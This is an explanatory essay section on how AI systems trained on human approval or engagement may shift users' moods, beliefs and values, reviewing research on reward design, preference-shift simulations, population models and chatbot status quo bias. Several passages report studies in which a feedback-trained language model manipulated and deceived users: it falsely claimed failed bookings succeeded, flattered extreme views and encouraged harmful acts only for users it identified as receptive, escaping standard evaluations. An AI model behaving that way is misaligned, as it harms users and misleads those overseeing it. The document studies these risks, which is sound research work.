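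## Why a system trained on human approval may change the people who approve

The standard way to train a chatbot on people's ratings is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, on these choices to predict how much people would approve of a new answer. They then adjust the chatbot by trial and error so that its answers score higher. Some companies also train chatbots on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. Recommendation systems mostly learn from clicks and viewing time.

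These methods treat approval as a measure of how good an answer is. But a person's approval also depends on her mood, her beliefs and what she values, and the answers may change all three. A system can raise its score either by serving her better or by making her easier to please, and the training procedure doesn't distinguish between the two. The second can happen even if nobody intends it and the system has no plan or concept of values, because trial and error keeps whatever raised the score.

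### When changing someone pays

Suppose the woman who moved for the job uses an app that picks something for her to watch each evening. She likes quiet films about families, but the app has few of them, so if it serves her present tastes, her approval averages 0.6 per session on a scale from 0 to 1. The app also has thousands of videos about successful entrepreneurs, and it could steer her towards those instead. Her approval would drop to 0.3 for the first five sessions. By then her tastes would have shifted, and her approval would be 0.9 in every later session.

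| Sessions counted | Serve her present tastes | Shift her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| 20, judged by her original tastes | 12.0 | 4.5 |

If engineers train the app to maximise approval over 20 sessions, shifting her tastes is the better strategy. The last row uses an assumed score of only 0.2 for each of the later sessions, judged by her original tastes. By that standard, shifting her tastes is little more than a third as good as serving them, but the company would see only the approval score of 15 in its data.

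*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) identifies two conditions for this problem. The content has to influence the user's opinions, and the changed opinions have to influence the score. Little can be done about the first condition, since almost any content influences people a little. The paper therefore suggests removing the second by scoring the system on the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. In the example, that means training the app on the last row of the table.

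Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the broader term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. Such a change isn't always bad. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake also changes the data it receives, as intended. A news recommender can cause a shift by changing what readers are interested in or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The two can look alike in a company's figures, much as generational replacement can look like people changing their minds in opinion polls. If moderate readers leave, the average user becomes keener on extreme news even though nobody's interests have changed.

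Simulations show that ordinary training can lead a system to the first route. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove their preferences towards a single spot, and one trained only on the next choice did the same less strongly. When the recommendations were random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. But the researchers designed these users to be malleable, so the simulation can't show how far real people's preferences would move.

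### A reward that depends on the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem mathematically. Engineers usually describe a system that learns by trial and error as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed rule gives the system a reward. In a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, the rule depends on the condition of a person, written θ. The model has five parts:

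- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible conditions of the person
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in condition θ, leads to state s′ and a person in condition θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the rating that a person in condition θ would give to that step

In the fourth part, an action can change the person as well as the world. In the fifth, any version of the person can rate any step, including steps that happen while she is in a different condition. The system therefore has no single total to maximise until someone decides which version's ratings count.

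θ covers everything that affects a person's ratings, including moods and beliefs. A change in θ is often not a change in values.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. The total ratings over three steps depend on whether the original Bob or the believer gives them.

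| Who rates the three steps | Leave him alone | Show him theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a believer | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

No course of action is best by everyone's ratings, which Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*.

### Eight ways to decide whose ratings count

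They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her starting views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the system | Can't help her do better than that |
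| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Ignores later costs |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers the right one | Someone has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often permits only inaction |

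Recommenders that maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Under this objective, converting Bob becomes the better strategy from the third step onwards. Chatbot training is closer to the final objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Under the final objective, converting Bob is the better strategy after just one step, because once converted he would score his own conversion at 100, while leaving him alone would score only 10.

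Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him believing, and to win him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the system later may not help, because Bob would again say that he wants more conspiracy theories.

Optimising initial reward can also push a person away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would be miserable. Natural shifts reward would also favour this outcome, because without the system he would never have become a poet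 and would have gone on wanting to. Privileged reward fails too if the designer decides that the ambition is his true preference.

The constrained objective rules out such pushes by requiring the system to let his preferences develop as they would have without it. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system can meet this requirement only by doing nothing. A therapy chatbot held to this requirement would be useless, because people go to therapy partly to change.

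Myopic reward, which counts only immediate results, removes any incentive to shape a person's future tastes, but it doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and erodes trust later, so a system that counts only the next click will favor it. A longer horizon gives a better result in this case. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

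Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system at all. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. The system may therefore influence the person if all the versions agree that it helps. In Bob's case the versions disagree, so only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran expect the same to happen in many real settings.

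Another example suggests that no ninth formula would solve the problem. Diana is tired and lying on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100, but once she is active she rates it at 100. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, and hardly anyone would want the system to convert Bob, but a rule based only on the numbers has to treat them alike. One could object that the model omits relevant facts, such as whether Diana signed up for the nudges. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. That seems right in general, though recording whether someone asked to be influenced would distinguish many cases like these two.

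The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Several definitions also rely on a comparison with a system that does nothing. It is hard to say how someone who has used an assistant daily since childhood would have developed without it.

### Language models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. Each conversation lasted one or two turns. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the model on those with especially good or bad feedback.

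Within a few rounds, the model was behaving harmfully in all four settings tested. It encouraged therapy users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.

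Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while everyone else got sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. A company that relied only on such tests, or on most surveys of users, would therefore miss the harm.

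Filtering the training data helped only partly. When another model removed harmful conversations before each round of training, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice than lying.

These results are strong evidence of manipulation but weaker evidence that the models change people. The researchers chose the 2% figure, so it doesn't estimate how many real users are vulnerable. The therapy and political models exploited what users already wanted, while the booking model took advantage of what users couldn't see. Only the advice setting resembles the app example, because users who did the harmful thing had a good experience and could then rate later answers more highly. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic.

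The researchers did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that used human judges. After training on human feedback, a model became better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. Changing someone's belief about one answer is very different from changing their values.

### Products already in use

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users. The company later explained that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode shows that the pressure Williams and colleagues simulated exists in a real product. It also fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could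 distort their judgement.

Some companies train AI systems on whether people keep using them, rather than only on whether people approve of a single answer. Robert Irvine and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had trained companion chatbots on signs that users would keep talking. In tests on a commercial platform, conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. Qingpeng Cai and colleagues described a short-video service that trains its recommender directly on whether users return.

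These results can't show that the systems changed what anyone wanted, because people also come back to a product that is simply better. To show that the incentive in the example had shaped a product, researchers would need to know that users' preferences had changed, that this change raised the product's score, and that training had favoured the system's behaviour for that reason. The experiment on X's feed established only the first, for opinions on current events.

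### How much protection short horizons give

One objection is that companies train most chatbots on single answers or single conversations. In the app example, the gains from shifting the woman's tastes don't outweigh the losses within ten sessions. Training that scored each session separately would not credit the early sessions with the later gains, so it would not favor shifting her tastes.

This is a good argument against expecting slow changes, but it doesn't apply to quick ones. Flattery, a false claim that a booking succeeded, and a persuasive wrong answer can all raise approval within one conversation. The simulated recommender that optimized only one step ahead still changed users' preferences, though less than the one that optimized over a long horizon.

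It is also hard to be sure that a system's horizon is short. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a whole point in the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. But a learner that counts only the current round should defect, and with ordinary training the learner almost always did.

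The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although each one's objective still covered only the current round. Selection favoured learners that happened to cooperate, because they collected the points that cooperation earned in later rounds. Learners cooperated even when selection took place after every round, probably because a learner that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated in the previous round too and is benefiting from that. In a toy news recommender, adding population-based training made predictions improve faster and shifted readers' interests further.

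Companies may do something similar without meaning to. If a firm trains each version of a chatbot on single answers but releases the version that keeps the most users after a month, it is selecting for effects that take a month to appear. But comparing five versions applies much less selection pressure than comparing thousands, so the firm is less likely to come across a subtle way of changing people.

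In the one direct test of longer horizons with language models, Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence of what better methods would produce.

For values, the settled dispositions model is a stronger reason to doubt the incentive than short horizons are. Suppose the woman's new tastes last only five sessions before she returns to her old ones. The app would then alternate between earning 0.3 for five sessions and 0.9 for the next five, an average of 0.6. It earns the same by serving her present tastes, so it gains nothing by changing her. Carroll and colleagues prove that an incentive to influence people must appear once the horizon is long enough, if the changed person gives higher ratings on average. But their proof covers cases in which the person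 can't change back, and most adults do seem to return to their old values after a passing influence.

Training would therefore tend to produce systems that raise approval by changing people's moods or beliefs rather than their values. Changing a mood or belief can take minutes, while a lasting change in an adult's values usually takes years. The incentive to change values would be strongest where the change is most likely to last, as with teenagers, or with adults who follow new accounts or join new groups that reinforce it.

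### People who know that they are training an AI

People also behave differently because a system is learning from them. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool have studied this with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so people who turn down a low one are giving up money for fairness or to punish the proposer.

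*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which participants played a game that involved responding to offers from other people or from an AI. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, playing for $1 to $6, according to WashU, where the work took place. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game. These participants rejected unfair offers more often, even though doing so lost them money. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* reports earlier experiments in which people did this even when they would never encounter the AI they were training.

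The participants apparently showed the AI how they thought it should behave, rather than how they would normally behave. Suppose 40% of people usually reject an offer of $2 out of $10, but 55% do so when they are training an AI. A system that learns from the second group will overestimate how often people insist on fairness. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Ho compares the problem to facial recognition software that works less well for people of colour, partly because its training data are unrepresentative. The comparison is only partly apt because the players, unlike the people missing from the photographs, chose what to teach, and their stricter standard may be the one they would endorse on reflection.

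The effect probably matters more for paid raters, who always know they are training a system, than for users who press thumbs-up without thinking about it. It may also differ between subjects; for example, someone who wants an AI to be fair might still reward it for flattering her.

The change in behaviour continued after the researchers told participants that their decisions no longer trained anything. In *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, Ho describes the change as habitual. Bardi and Goodwin's consistency maintenance could also explain it, since a person who has just turned down several low offers may conclude that fairness matters to her more than she had thought. A habit confined to the game would soon fade, while a new view of herself might affect how she divides money or work with other people. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the game alone, but they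 could with a values questionnaire some weeks later. If the change lasted, people's values could shift without any advice or persuasion from the AI, because they had been trying to set it a good example.

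## What happens when a whole population uses AI assistants

An assistant that changes one person's values can also affect people who never use it, because friends, relatives and colleagues influence one another. In a society where most people use assistants, these effects might add up or cancel out. Researchers can't run an experiment on a whole society, so they mostly study this with mathematical models. The oldest models represent influence as a kind of averaging.

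### Opinions as averages

In statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rate, from 0 to 10, how far people should put family before career. They start at 2, 4 and 9, and each gives half the weight to their own rating and a quarter to each of the others'. After one round, Ana's rating is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.25. After a few more rounds, all three ratings are very close to 5.

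Real groups rarely agree so completely. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness to the model, so that people never quite let go of their first opinion:

new opinion = a × (weighted average) + (1 − a) × (first opinion)

Here a is a person's openness to influence. If it is 0.5 for all three friends, they move closer together but go on disagreeing.

| | Start | DeGroot, one round | DeGroot, in the end | Friedkin and Johnsen, one round | Friedkin and Johnsen, in the end |
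|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4.25 | 5 | 3.13 | 3.29 |
| Ben | 4 | 4.75 | 5 | 4.38 | 4.43 |
| Cleo | 9 | 6.00 | 5 | 7.50 | 7.29 |

DeGroot's model resembles the active updating model from the panel studies, while Friedkin and Johnsen's is closer to the settled dispositions model. The settled dispositions model fitted most of the survey items better, so Friedkin and Johnsen's model probably describes most adults better.

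### Adding a personal assistant

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, extend these models to a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. Their model has three main quantities, each a list of numbers that describes a set of values:

- V, the values the user holds now
- M, the assistant's model of the user's values
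- E, the "environment", meaning the values that would serve her best in her present circumstances

E can change slowly or suddenly. As a population ages, for example, more people have to look after their parents, and they may benefit from giving caring more weight than they used to. A new technology or an ecological crisis could change E a lot at once.

At each step, the assistant updates its model by moving a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values:

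new M = M + λ(V − M)

The user's values change for four reasons:

new V = V + exploration + s(N − V) + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

*Exploration* is a small random change, such as when someone tries something new and likes it. The term with s pulls her towards N, the average values of the people closest to her, much as in DeGroot's model. The term with α pulls her towards the assistant's picture of her. The last term, experience, pulls her towards whatever works in her circumstances.

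Suppose the woman who moved for the job has spent two years asking an assistant about her career, and then her mother falls ill. Experience and friends may pull her towards giving family more weight. But when she asks how to spend a free weekend, the assistant still plans for the ambitious person it has on record. The pull of the assistant is therefore a pull from her own past. It resembles the stubbornness in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, except that the anchor slowly follows her. (Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but what it measures in the equation is how much the assistant influences the user.)

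### Trust that depends on agreement

The model also includes the probability P that the user relies on her assistant for a task:

P = exp(−γ × (distance between V and M)²)

With γ = 5, the paper's usual setting, she relies on the assistant 99% of the time if the distance is 0.05, but only 29% of the time if it is 0.5. An assistant that flatters her can hide how out of date its model is. The paper represents this by reducing γ. If flattery cuts γ by 80%, she relies on the assistant 78% of the time even at a distance of 0.5.

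This formula doesn't include E, so if the user and the assistant agree, she keeps using it even when what they agree on no longer fits her circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*.

The trap is weaker in the paper's equations than in its description. The paper describes a loop in which trust leads to more use and more use leads to more influence. In the equations, however, P affects only how many tasks the assistant does for the user, and therefore how well she fares. α stays the same, so the assistant would influence a user who had almost given up on it as strongly as one who consulted it all day.

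### How far behind a user falls

The downside of the assistant's pull is easiest to calculate for one user with no friends and no random exploration, when E moves at a constant speed v. After a while, V and M also move at that speed, each a fixed distance behind E.

The assistant's model moves by λ(V − M) at each step. That has to equal v, so:

V − M = v/λ

Experience moves the user forwards by w(E − V) at each step, and the assistant holds her back by α(V − M), which is αv/λ. The difference also has to equal v:

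w(E − V) − αv/λ = v

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

The table uses v = 0.001, w = 0.05 and, where there is an assistant, α = 0.2.

| | No assistant | Assistant that learns slowly (λ = 0.02) | Assistant that learns quickly (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's distance behind E | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| The same distance in steps | 20 | 220 | 40 |
| Assistant's distance behind the user | | 0.05 | 0.005 |
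| How often she relies on it | | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Tomašev and colleagues reach the same formula in their theoretical analysis, which they worked out with Google's Gemini model and then checked. Without an assistant, the user trails her circumstances by 20 steps. With the slow-learning assistant she trails by 220, although its pull is no stronger than the fast learner's.

The distance between the user and her assistant doesn't depend on α. If α doubles to 0.4, the user of the slow-learning assistant falls 0.42 behind E, but she stays only 0.05 from her assistant and still relies on it 99% of the time. So she can't judge how much the assistant is holding her back by how closely it matches her.

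Friends don't change the average user's lag either if everyone's circumstances change in the same way. Their influences on one another cancel out, however strong they are.

### Shocks and slow institutions

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. In one set of runs, they suddenly moved E by 0.8 and counted the steps until users were doing 90% as well as before. Recovery took much longer when the pull was stronger, and took longest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After an extreme shock of 1.5, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with α = 0.5 was still badly adapted and using its assistants heavily when the run ended 120 steps later.

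The paper describes such a population as trapped, but a proof in its appendix shows that the effect of any shock eventually fades. With the settings in the table, a user without an assistant takes about 14 steps to move halfway to the new E, compared with 27 for a user with the fast learner and 133 for a user with the slow one.

This affects the meaning of *value lock-in*, a state in which values stop adapting because the systems people rely on hold them in place. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) discusses features of the world that stay fixed for an extremely long time, for instance under a totalitarian regime that AI helps to keep in power. Nothing in the basic model lasts that long, because its users do adapt, though late.

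The delay could matter more if circumstances depend partly on what people value, as laws and institutions do. In an extension of the model, outside pressures push E forwards at a speed v, while institutions pull it back towards the population's average values with a strength κ. The speed at which E actually moves is then:

v ÷ [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

If κ and w are both 0.05, a society without assistants moves at half the speed of the outside pressures. With the slow-learning assistant, it moves at a twelfth of that speed. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*, because people and institutions hold each other back. It would also be hard to notice, because the institutions would have nearly stopped moving. By the same formulas, people would be only about 0.02 behind their institutions, compared with 0.22 when institutions ignored people.

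### What happens to diversity

Suppose a society consists of two groups, and the best values are +1 for one and −1 for the other. If circumstances are stable, personal assistants don't bring the groups closer together, because each assistant's model of its user comes to match her values and then stops pulling them in any direction. The groups converge because they influence each other. If that influence is as strong as the influence of experience, they settle at about +0.33 and −0.33, so neither group ends up with the values that are best for it.

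Assistants have this effect only if they have something in common. Companies train their models on shared principles, and *IssueBench* found that different companies' models lean the same way on most political issues. To represent this, another extension moves every assistant's model partly towards one fixed set of values that developers choose. Suppose that set is halfway between the groups, at 0, and pulls each assistant's model as strongly as the user does. With α = 0.2, the two groups end up at +0.33 and −0.33 even if their members never meet. If the groups also influence each other as before, they end up at +0.2 and −0.2.

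Assistants that learn from one another's output would also become more alike. In a simulation of two unconnected users, their assistants' models converged with each other faster than they adapted to the users.

### Letting the assistant loosen its grip

Tomašev and colleagues propose *adaptive alignment*, in which α falls when the user is far from E and returns to normal once she has caught up. In their simulation of a sudden shock, a constant α of 0.8 held the user near her old values, and lowering α let her move away from them. But the assistant's model had not changed, so it pulled her back when α recovered. The user did better when λ also rose after the shock, because the assistant then learned her new values quickly. Tomašev and colleagues warn that adjusting this quickly could make a real system swing back and forth.

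The larger difficulty is that both rules use the distance between V and E. An assistant could calculate that distance only if it already knew which values best suited the user's circumstances, in which case it could simply tell her. The paper accepts that a real system would need some indirect signal but doesn't identify one.

### How realistic the model is

The model assumes that people should follow every movement of E. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when a society is changing for the worse, for example by eroding human rights, and that an assistant anchored to people's old values might then be protective. The model can show how quickly people follow a change, but whether lock-in is wrong depends on what the change is.

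They also prove that any increase in α makes a user worse off. This result is nearly built into the model, because its assistant has information only about who the user used to be. Real assistants can tell people about things they haven't experienced, such as how other families manage when a parent needs care. If the assistant also doubled w, the speed at which the fast learner in the table learns from her circumstances, her lag would be 0.02, the same as without an assistant.

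A more serious problem is that everyone in the model is an active updater, in Kiley and Vaisey's sense. The effects of the assistant and of experience never fade on their own, and nobody has a baseline to return to. In most adults, such a baseline probably slows change far more than any assistant has. The model also has no births or deaths, so it leaves out generational replacement. If that is the main way values change, slowing change in adults would make little difference. To slow change across the population, assistants would have to slow it in the young, who have the least past for an assistant to record.

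Everyone in the model has a personal assistant, but many British adults in Ofcom's survey hadn't used a chatbot in the previous six months.

Finally, nobody has measured α or λ, and the lag depends on their ratio. Experiments measure how far people move after one conversation, whereas α is the strength of a pull that continues through months of daily use. A chatbot that mostly responds to what a user has just told it may learn quickly enough to cause little delay, while an assistant that relies on a profile it built two years ago could cause a long one. The model can therefore show researchers which quantities to measure, but it can't predict how far any real population would fall behind.

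### Chatbots and existing policies

*Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, University of Waterloo, Canada, 2026) tested real chatbots for *status quo bias*, which is a preference for the present state of things because it is the present state.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) used 24 scenarios in which cutting emissions conflicted with animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. Each scenario had 100 versions, with the size of the trade-off running from 1% to 100%, and every version was presented both as a new policy and as an existing one. In one case, a political staffer asked whether to stop wind turbines during bird migration, which would lose 1% of their emissions savings. The chatbot said no. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked whether to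 repeal it, the same chatbot said to keep it.

Across 28,800 answers, six chatbots recommended going ahead with a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. The chatbots were thus about twice as likely to recommend a policy if it already existed. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) describes them as 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping existing policy, but that figure is a ratio of *odds*, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The two averages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. The published figure presumably comes from comparing matched answers within each scenario, which tends to give a larger number.

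The bias toward existing policy was the same whether that policy helped or harmed the climate, so it isn't a political lean. People have this bias too. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy by Changing the Process of Opinion Formation* (2023) describes an experiment in which a nationally representative Irish sample rated a town layout designed for walking and cycling lower when they read that it was planned than when they read that it already existed.

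But the chatbots' answers may instead reflect a general tendency to say "no" or a preference for inaction. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes work by Maximilian Maier of University College London and colleagues, in which language models favoured inaction more than people did and leaned towards answering "no". As in Lyu and colleagues' second study, a tendency to say "no" could look like a preference for existing policies, because a chatbot with that tendency would refuse both to introduce a policy and to repeal one. Asking whether to *keep* the policy would separate the two explanations. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on biases in language models, notes that psychologists had separated a preference for inaction from status quo bias in people by 1992. A case in which doing nothing leads to change can tell them apart.

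The practical result for officials who ask a chatbot for advice is similar whichever explanation is right. If many of them followed the advice, institutions would change more slowly, as in double stagnation. However, the study measured only what chatbots recommend, not what anyone did afterwards.

The policy questions also differ from the model because the chatbots favoured the policy in place, not the user's own past values. The advice on cars comes closer to the model. Chatbots were about four times as likely to recommend an electric car to someone whose previous car was electric, though the researchers call this result tentative. They also recommended electric cars more often to users in regions where these cars were common, but in almost every region they did so less often than people there were buying them. Wynes and colleagues suggest that the training data may be out of date, which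 would make M old for everyone at once. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear status quo bias.

### One adviser for everyone

Most chatbots today learn more from the combined feedback of many users than from the person they are talking to. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a population that shares one adviser of this kind. They worry that when the adviser repeats people's own opinions back to them, people will mistake this for independent confirmation.

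Suppose Ana thinks a local school is bad and says so to a chatbot that learns from what its users tell it. Later she asks the chatbot about the school, it says the school is bad, and she becomes more confident. She has counted her own opinion twice, because the chatbot's answer was partly based on it. When she repeats her opinion more confidently, the chatbot learns from that too.

In the model, each person gathers noisy evidence about some fact and combines it with the adviser's view. Let a be the weight the adviser gives each person's view, and b the weight each person gives the adviser's. With n people, the loop feeds itself when:

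n × a × b > 1

Qiu and colleagues prove that above that threshold, the population is certain to settle on a false answer and grow ever more confident in it. This is lock-in in the strong sense, because new evidence no longer corrects the error. At or below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. For 100 people, a and b need only be a little above 0.1 to exceed it.

A population of millions may not cross the threshold as easily as its size suggests, because a and b probably shrink as the population grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private conversation with five friends. Real chatbots also learn from sources other than their users, and people check facts. The theorem concerns questions with a true answer, so it applies to values only by analogy. People could become more certain of their values in the same way,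 but there would be no true answer to compare those values with.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic such as whether population decline is good. Another copy played the authority that pooled their opinions and reported back. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. Averaging alone would have left them in the middle, as it did with Ana, Ben and Cleo. The language model must have been amplifying one side, perhaps because such models favour popular views. But the simulated people were the same model as the authority and were told how far to trust it, so they may have adopted its views much more easily than real people would.

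### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for such a loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion, and scored how varied these were. The score was low if most messages were about closely related concepts.

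The variety of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. A loop that affects everyone should have lowered it in both groups. The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. The trend in variety turned downwards after all three switches that the researchers could test, though the result for one of them depended on how they measured variety.

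They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures of variety fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and something else may have changed around the same dates. The measure is also only distantly related to values, because it tracks how varied users' messages are. If an election is coming and more people ask about it, their messages will become less varied even though nobody has changed their mind. A new version that is better at one kind of task could have the same effect by attracting more of those requests. The data are consistent with a feedback loop but are weak evidence for one.

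### Language, opinions and values

People's writing can become more similar without their views converging. Two people may send the same condolence message because the same assistant drafted it, yet feel quite differently about the person who died.

There is fairly good evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. In 2023, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He reported that people who wrote essays with a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback produced more similar essays than people who wrote alone. The original GPT-3 had no such effect. The similarity came from the model's text, and the sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories also resembled one another more. In a 2025 study by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues, 118 people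 in India and the United States wrote about their own cultures. AI suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mostly by making the Indians write more like the Americans.

The experiments on co-writing show that an assistant with a slant can move people's opinions towards its position. But if everyone moves by the same amount in the same direction, they disagree as much as before. Opinions converge if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the assistant's position. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo's opinions score 2, 4 and 9, and the assistant's position is 5. If each moves a tenth of the way towards it, their scores become 2.3, 4.1 and 8.6, and the spread shrinks by a tenth. To detect convergence, researchers have to compare the spread of answers as well as the averages, and few experiments with AI do.

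There is almost no evidence that values converge, and Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence among their 200 participants. But a study that small could easily miss it, because measuring the spread of values precisely takes many people. An experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in the standard deviation.

Existing large surveys could detect smaller changes. The European Social Survey has included a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire since 2002, so researchers could check whether values within each country become less varied as more people use assistants. Migration and schooling also affect how varied values are, so researchers would also need to compare places where people adopted assistants early with places where they adopted them later, as La Ferrara and colleagues did with television in Brazil.

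## Which changes in values are legitimate

A survey could show that AI assistants had changed people's values without showing that anything had gone wrong. Parents, teachers and friends change people's values too, and people are often grateful for it. Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, begins a series of essays on what she calls the *value change problem*, the problem of building AI systems that neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. A workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, gives the argument in three premises:

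1. Human values are malleable rather than fixed.
2. Some changes in values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems increasingly affect how people's values change.

If all three are true, a system can do wrong by causing an illegitimate change or by hindering a legitimate one.

For the first premise, Ammann describes several kinds of value change. Anna gives up meat because she comes to believe that animals matter morally. Bob, who has always valued courage, comes to value compassion as well. Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state can keep the peace, so her adult values weren't already fixed in childhood.

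The panel studies are compatible with this premise, which requires only that values sometimes change. The third premise is less well supported. AI systems clearly affect people's attitudes and beliefs, but nobody has yet shown that they cause lasting changes in adults' value hierarchies.

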